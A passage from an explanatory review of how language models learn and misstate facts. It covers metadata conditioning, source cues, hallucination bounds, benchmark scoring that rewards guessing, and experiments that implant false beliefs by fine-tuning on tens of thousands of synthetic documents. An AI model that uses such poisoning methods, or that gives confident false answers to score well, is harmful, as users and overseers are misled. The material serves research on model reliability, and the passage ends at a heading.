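In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of pretraining and counted the loss only on the page itself. They left the names out for the last 10% because a model that had always seen them did much worse without them.

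A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and reached 56.7% only after 240 billion tokens. But the new method did not lower the loss on ordinary text, where perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model trained on the same amount of data.

The model may have learned which sites to rely on. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. Random codes worked just as well as domain names in training, but the model could still have learned reliability from them. If a code always stands for the same site, a model can learn how reliable the text marked with that code is, as happened with Krasheninnikov's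 tags.

However, short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" also worked almost as well, even though a topic is a much weaker sign of reliability. The benefit may come simply from grouping similar pages. Gao and colleagues leave both explanations open.

Later studies found that the benefit depends on the label and the test. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the two models' final scores were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

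In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried more detailed labels:

| Label before each document | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, unlimited categories | 47.3% |

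Only the detailed labels helped, and combining the web address with the fine-grained quality score did not help further. The quality score estimates a page's educational value, not its accuracy. A web address can also make a page easier to predict regardless of the source's reliability, because the end of the address often summarises the page and reveals some of its words.

Labels can even do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences from artificial grammars, half of them with labels showing which rules had produced the sequence. In tests without labels, these models had about the same average loss as a model trained without any labels.

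When asked to continue a sequence from its first five symbols, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while the model trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 50 symbols, they succeeded 83% and 82% of the time, respectively. The labels had apparently weakened the model's ability to identify the kind of text from a short opening. This fits the finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt included examples.

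Developers have nonetheless adopted the method. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose pretraining texts each began with their content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where news articles came from, and most of the benefit came from the web address. Some of that benefit is unrelated to trust, because two newspapers in different countries can give different correct answers to the same question, and the address helps a model tell which answer applies.

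### When false text looks reliable

A source cue works only as long as presentation and accuracy go together. Suppose newspaper-style texts are right 95% of the time and casual posts 80%, and their errors are independent. If a newspaper-style text and a casual post disagree, and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the newspaper-style text is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} = 0.83$$

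Favouring the newspaper style is therefore sensible on average. But if someone fabricates an article in flawless newspaper style, a model that relies on that cue will also give the fabricated claim a probability of 83%. That figure describes a class of texts, so evidence about the particular claim has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculation or other facts that the claim would contradict.

If fabricated articles brought the accuracy of newspaper-style text down to 80%, the style would no longer help a model predict whether a claim is accurate, and below 80% it would be a sign of inaccuracy. A model could learn that the style had become less reliable only if enough other texts contradicted the fabrications. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could support each other and so make unreliable sources look consistent. If most pages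 named Lindbergh as the first to fly nonstop across the Atlantic, a specialist site that correctly credits Alcock and Brown would seem less reliable.

Studies of finished models test how they respond to false claims that look authoritative. The models read these claims in a prompt rather than training on them, so the results show how models respond to source cues, but not how they learned to. Reuters, in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), described tests in which models accepted false advice in realistic hospital notes almost 47% of the time, but misinformation from Reddit posts only 9% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of presentation because the Reddit posts contained common health myths, which models have probably seen people debunk, while the researchers had made up the errors in the hospital notes.

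Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed this difference by using equally plausible facts about fictional people, places and products, all in the same table format. They named a source for each of two conflicting tables and measured how 13 models' probabilities shifted. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

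Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice under the same username, every model favoured it over the government's. Putting two usernames above a single copy had much less effect. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it, so copies can easily mislead them.

Models also differ in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and told them that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Google's Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while the rates for the GPT and Qwen models barely changed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were especially likely to follow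 a false claim when it was presented as the official result of a lookup tool.

Whether a formal style makes misinformation more misleading depends on the question. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* found that encyclopedia-style and scientific misinformation misled models more on questions about a single fact, while news reports and confidently worded text misled them more on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

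Citing authoritative names in training documents sometimes makes no difference to how well a model learns the documents' claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that asserted false claims, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The models learned the claims equally well whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced the models' belief in the claims on some tests. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly.

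This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with conflicting biographies. There, the model had to choose between two versions that appeared equally often, whereas the synthetic documents, typically 40,000 of them, all supported the same claim. With that much agreement, a source cue may have been of little use.

Cues such as formatting and spelling should matter most for isolated facts, such as the name of a ship's second mate. A forged crew list might look like an archive's catalogue and give the wrong name, while a descendant's misspelled post gives the right one. If nothing else in the corpus mentions him, a model can weigh the two names only by how they are presented, which favors the forged list.

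## Why do models state falsehoods even when the training text is accurate?

Models copy some of their false statements from what people wrote. Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA* to measure these, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In 2021, the best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form. That makes sense if larger models match their training text more closely, including its misconceptions.

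Post-training has since reduced such errors. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA*, and that post-training improved its score considerably. The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score from a recent model may partly reflect answers in its training data.

Removing every misconception from the training text would prevent a base model from copying them, but it would still make false statements because it also assigns probabilities to facts that the text does not contain.

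### Facts missing from the training text

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement made by a model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows why a model that predicts well will hallucinate even if it has trained only on true statements.

One of their examples is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write such posts. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write its own posts, it will make up people and lunches, and most of these posts will be false.

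How often this happens depends on how much new text reports facts that the training text lacks. The mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a quantity. Suppose a birdwatcher has listed 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are the only sighting of their species. If we took one sighting off the list at random and treated it as her next, it would be a new species only if it was one of those 200. The chance that her actual next sighting is a new species is therefore about 20%.

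The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the statements in the training text are singleton facts, about 20% of the statements in new text of the same kind will be ones the model has not seen. A well-calibrated model gives unseen statements about that much probability. If nothing distinguishes the true ones and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with at least 99% probability,

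$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

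Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the items occurs exactly once no matter how large the dataset grows, so even a corpus covering much of the web may contain many facts only once. The minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats. Developers also work to remove duplicate pages from their training data.

### Asking whether an output is valid

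In 2025, Kalai and colleagues generalised the result to also cover answers to questions and replies such as "I don't know". Their argument is based on the idea that writing valid text is harder than recognising it.

They imagine a test made up of plausible strings of text. Half come from the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors, and the other half are false strings picked at random. For each string, the test asks whether it is valid. Any language model can take this test. If E is the set of plausible false strings and |E| is their number, the model's answer is "valid" when it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, and "not valid" otherwise. The theorem links the share of wrong answers on this test to the share of false strings among the model's own outputs:

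$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid strings and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from the test's threshold and its mix of strings. The test accepts a false string only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The |E| false strings share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model therefore writes any accepted false string at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

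Suppose the test rejects valid strings that make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model gives strings at or below the threshold a total probability of about 30%, matching their share of the text. Valid strings account for little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false strings, so the model's error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

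The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the strings above the threshold and the share of the training text that these strings make up. Lowering the next-token loss tends to close this gap. Call the set of strings above the threshold A, and as before write P for the distribution of the training text and Q for the model's. Multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss becomes

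$$L(s) = L(1) - P(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 - Q(A) + s\,Q(A)\bigr)$$

and its rate of change at s = 1 is Q(A) − P(A), which has the size of δ.

If the model gives the strings in A a total probability of 70% but they make up 60% of the text, the rate of change is 0.1, and making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. This support is only indirect, because choosing among four options is a different task from writing facts.

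A model can have a small δ without much knowledge. For example, a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would have a δ of zero, but nearly everything it wrote would be false.

### Unknown birthdays

Consider a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. A sensible model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. When the test concerns a particular question, the threshold is one divided by the number of wrong answers, which here is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the test rejects them all, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half the test, the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives

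$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} = 0.9973$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 0.9973.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are facts that appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it guesses a date for each of them, it will be wrong on 19.9% of all birthday questions (0.2 × 364/365).

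These errors can all come from birthdays missing from the training text, rather than from the singletons. In a supplement to the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, and guesses for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, but its error rate is still about 20%. The singleton share matters because it indicates how many birthdays are missing. A real network may also forget some of the birthdays it saw once, which would add errors.

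The formal guarantee is weaker than this estimate when there is little data. It holds with 99% probability and equals the estimate minus 2/364 and minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is therefore 7.7% rather than 20% with a million birthday statements, and 18.0% with 100 million.

### What the floor does not cover

Facts that appear many times or follow a rule have no such minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely misspell words or get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong.

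Models also get things wrong for reasons unrelated to singletons. Chatbots became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in several places, such as catalogues, reference lists and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

Sometimes the design of a model prevents it from getting an answer right. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether the next words should be "her mind" or "his mind". If the "She" and "He" versions of the sentence are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

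A more recent example is letter counting. When asked how many times D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered one.

A model can also avoid this minimum error rate by abstaining. One that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and a database combined with a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions and abstain on the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But these systems are badly calibrated as models of text, because they would often answer "I don't know" about a birthday, where people usually write a date.

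Pretraining penalizes a model for abstaining. Suppose a new obituary gives a birthday that the model has never seen, and each date is a single token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the loss on the date is 5.9 nats. If it gives 99% of its probability to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, the loss is 10.5 nats. Guessing has the lower loss, even though a date the model generates this way is almost certain to be false.

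Adding statements such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" to the training text would only partly help, because a calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the text does, not whenever it lacks the answer. The floor on the error rate exists because every corpus is finite. With unlimited error-free text, the model could match the distribution exactly and write only true statements.

### Does the singleton share predict errors?

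In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction by training models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. "Monofact" is another name for a singleton fact.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 lists from the film database IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists among the models' outputs rose from almost zero to about 50%.

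The singleton share alone would have predicted nearly 100% at the top of that range, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality term by term because the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models. Models that used more preceding items also made fewer errors, so model design mattered as well as the data.

They then fine-tuned two models from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family on made-up biographies. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and wrote fewer false biographies.

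The theorem also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated in the right way. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating some examples to make the model overconfident about them. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

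In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training made hallucinations more common, but repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10%. The GPT-2 results are probably the better guide to chatbots, because most chatbots have a similar design. Repetition could also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often, and in a real corpus it would reinforce any false ones.

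These experiments support the direction of the predicted effect, but they don't measure its size in a model pretrained on ordinary text. The evidence from large models is less direct. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites several studies showing that models make up more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data. It also found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. Both results fit the theory, though rare concepts may also be harder for a model to store or recall.

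*Innovation* (2026) questions the assumptions of the proof. It points out that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the corpus relative to the number of unseen statements, so beyond a certain corpus size that form guarantees nothing. The objection matters less for facts with very many false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when. The paper also derives new lower bounds to complement the original ones.

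Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for facts about birthdays and lunches, but in science, known results make some untested ideas much more plausible than others. Under the original assumptions, a model would have almost no chance of stating a new truth.

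They therefore add a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true that is neither close to zero nor close to one. If a fraction γ of the probability that a model gives to these candidates goes to true ones, then

$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected falsehoods}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood, and when γ is one fifth, it makes one discovery for every four falsehoods. A higher singleton share raises the limit on both discoveries and falsehoods, because a calibrated model then more often makes statements that are not in its training text.

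Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose both chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently made more discoveries, defined as proposals that exactly matched results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. A high share of singletons in training data can therefore help as well as harm, at least in fields where the unseen facts are related to the known ones.

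### What happens when facts appear more often

The theorem treats a fact as either seen or unseen, but real models learn many facts gradually and from several documents. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) studied this by changing part of a model's training data and repeating that part of its training. The experiments used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have published its training data and copies of the model saved at different stages.

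In one experiment, researchers chose facts that a model had first learned during a particular stretch of early pretraining, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They then replaced every document from that stretch that mentioned both the subject (France) and the answer (Paris). These made up 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. After retraining, the model answered fewer of the chosen questions correctly, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed.

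The model still learned many of the facts, however. Its accuracy was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always picked the most common answer for that type of question. It failed to learn the facts at all only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17 to 44% of the documents.

Adding documents had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer from the next stretch of training to an earlier one, the model learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

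They also tried questions that can't be expressed as a pair of names, using three multiple-choice tests of school and general knowledge. This time they used a keyword search to find the documents most relevant to questions the model had just learned to answer. Replacing those documents lowered accuracy on those questions by 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the test and model size.

Both methods of finding documents are imprecise. A page can mention Paris and France without identifying Paris as the capital, and only a fraction of the matching pages contained enough information to answer the question. Nadkarni and colleagues also did not vary how often a fact appeared, so their results do not show how many repetitions a model needs.

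The results suggest that counting exact repetitions understates how much support the training text gives some facts. A model may learn that Paris is the capital of France partly from earlier training, or from pages that mention only Paris or only France. A fact that appears in just one document can be easier to learn if other documents discuss the same people and places.

### Why post-training leaves some guesses in place

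Post-training could teach a model to respond "I don't know" instead of guessing. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes false statements partly to how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a reasonable answer that contained errors.

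The effect shows up on *SimpleQA*, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the version of their paper published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison therefore came from its abstentions.

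Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers and told candidates so in advance.

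They tried the idea on four models, using a simple method to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Each cell below shows the model's average score without this method, followed by its average score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
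|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject it. But it raised every model's score when errors were penalized, whether or not the question stated the penalty, so the penalty itself is enough to reward abstaining. Stating the penalty allows the same model to guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is large.

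The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the method and would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows how scoring affects which version of a finished model looks best, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under the new rules, so it does not show that benchmark scores are the main reason hallucinations persist. They also acknowledge that "correct", "wrong" and "no answer" are crude categories that leave out hedged answers, such as "I would guess". Users also rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so a chatbot has to infer this from the question. For example, making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift.

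## What does a model take from false documents and wrong solutions?

When a fact is missing from its training text, a model has to guess. Training on a false text instead raises the probability of one particular wrong answer. But the model also learns from the rest of the text. A page that gives the wrong oven temperature for a cake can damage what a model knows about baking and still improve its English, because the page may also contain several hundred tokens of ordinary English about flour, eggs and ovens.

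### False claims in 40,000 documents

The most detailed evidence on what becomes of the false claim is in *Believe It or Not*. The claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F was one of 24 in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Events after its training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
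| Events before its training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, a language model wrote a description of a world where the claim was true, and then 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the usual next-token loss to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, on the mixture. In the main experiments, each copy of the model learned one claim.

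Besides repeating the false claims, the models generally used them in tasks that depended on the claims but weren't questions about them. The egregious claims were an exception. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

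The models also kept believing most of the claims when challenged. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and should answer from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. When Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning had little effect too, as Qwen3-32B switched sides in at most about 10% of cases when it reasoned before answering.

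When the same claims appeared only in its prompt, Llama used them in tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Training on the claims therefore made them more persistent than putting them in the prompt did.

The egregious claims were brittle. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A claim's success also depended on the probability the model gave it before this training. That probability, measured on the false option in a multiple-choice question, explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Unlikely claims were harder to instill because of what the model had learned earlier, so the same would probably be true of a real discovery that contradicted its earlier training text.

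The researchers also used probes like those described earlier to look inside the models. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test searched an 8-billion-parameter Llama for any signal that separated 20 implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of them, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the test may have detected that rather than disbelief.

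Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Larger models adopted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Training on 40,000 rewordings of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but it was much less effective at getting the model to use the claim elsewhere.

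Little else in the mixture contradicted these documents, since the ordinary web pages in it would seldom have mentioned the subject. False claims on the open web usually appear among correct ones on the same subject.

### Labels that say a document is false

Telling a model that a document is false only partly protects it from learning the document's claims. *Believe It or Not* tested this by starting every document with a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. A longer label also summarised the claims and identified the false parts. Both labels weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When asked, the model could easily tell from the labels that the documents were untrustworthy, so it either did not use that ability during training or learned the claims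 despite it.

The loss formula suggests why. A label adds to the context but doesn't change the tokens after it. Suppose the label lowers the probability of "450" to 5% where the document gives the oven temperature. The next token is still "450", so the gradient on that token's score has a size of 0.95, and training raises its probability. The fine-tuning data doesn't show how the model should answer questions about cakes when there is no label, so nothing in it prevents the higher probability from carrying over to those answers.

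The meaningless tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used did reduce what a model learned from a source, but only after other training text had contradicted that source. The labels here were in plain English, but nothing else in the fine-tuning data confirmed what they said. By the same reasoning, a fact-checking article should be safer to train on than a labelled falsehood, because it usually gives the right answer as well as the wrong one.

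The researchers did stop the learning by replacing the documents with chats between a user and an assistant. Each chat began with an instruction that listed the false claims, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model did not treat the claims as true. They think the training updates changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers.

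A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the false answers easy to predict, so training had little to change. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the longer label also summarised the claims, which should have made them easy to predict too, but it barely weakened the plausible ones. Telling the model to pretend also worked less well at the top of a document than in a chat, and nobody has explained why.

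### Damage beyond the claim itself

A follow-up study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), used the same method on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and found a side effect on the model's judgments of what is real. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, and then asked each copy whether various things were real or fictional.

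| Things the model judged | Average probability of "real", original model | After training on one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real, such as the Irrawaddy River | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Newly invented, such as the "Ondari River" | 0.8% | 34.3% |

The models still recognised real things, but they had become much more willing to accept invented ones as real. Most of the names in the test were unrelated to the false claims. The models probably learned to treat unfamiliar names as real because the training documents were full of confident statements about things that do not exist.

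Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about 1,025 claims, most of them false, and stated the claim in the prompt before each document. Although this model was trained on far more falsehoods, it gave newly invented things only an 11.6% probability of being real. Its training data also included ordinary instructions and some true claims, which may explain the low probability. But the result fits the idea that training does less to store a falsehood in a model when the prompt already states it.

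To test whether the models still represented the claims as false internally, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a method that shows which words a model's internal activity favours. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "wrong" or "mistaken" just after the model read a claim. The original model averaged 0.53 for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. Training a model on a false claim removed this sign of disbelief for that claim, with an average of 0.01, but left much of it for the false claims that other copies had learned, with an average of 0.32.

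### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Extra training can change a model even when all the text is true. To isolate the effect of falsehood, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared each model trained on false statements with one trained on true statements of the same form, in the same number and order. For example, one set included "The capital of France is Berlin", while the other had Paris in place of Berlin. Each country had 1,000 statements.

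They first compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after openings such as a simple statement or a geography note. They then used the models in a game where a program has to pick a given country's capital from a board of eight cities. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. It follows a fixed rule and chooses the city that best fits the answers. Only four of the questions separate the true capital from the false one, so the false capital beats the true one only if the model gets at least three of those wrong, or two if the tie-break favors the false capital.

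| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital picked in the game (true → false training) | Correct picks in the game (true → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
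| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in nearly every direct test but rarely acted on it in the game, where picks of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. This is partly because the direct test records only which capital has the higher probability, as in Krestnikov's pair accuracy, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. A few wrong answers in the game also don't necessarily change the final pick. But the gap already appeared in individual answers, before the program chose a capital. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with about 28% after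 truthful training.

This seems to conflict with *Believe It or Not*, where false claims affected how models did many kinds of task. Differences in the training texts probably explain much of the conflict. The capital statements were short and alike, while the synthetic documents were varied and worked out the consequences of the claim. Rewordings of a single description also transferred poorly in *Believe It or Not*. A false sentence on its own may mainly teach a model how to complete that sentence, while a large, varied set of documents built around the falsehood teaches it more.

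The game also showed damage that the direct test missed. With half as many false statements, two of the Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one. Its average lead for the true capital in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15.

Gemma's correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3, so many of the extra errors were other wrong answers. When some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, a third city can be the best fit.

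Later training did not reliably undo the harm. In one experiment, after 2,048 more updates on text that did not mention the affected countries, Qwen models named the false city in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In one set of runs, the models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but they picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never trained on the false statements reached 88.4% after the same correction.

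When false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the corrected model did not go back to the false capital, which it chose on only 25 of 825 boards, but its yes-or-no answers became almost unrelated to the questions. When the earlier training had included both true and false statements, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The correction results come from one model and three runs per condition, so the size of the drop in accuracy may differ in other models.

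### A false story without its number

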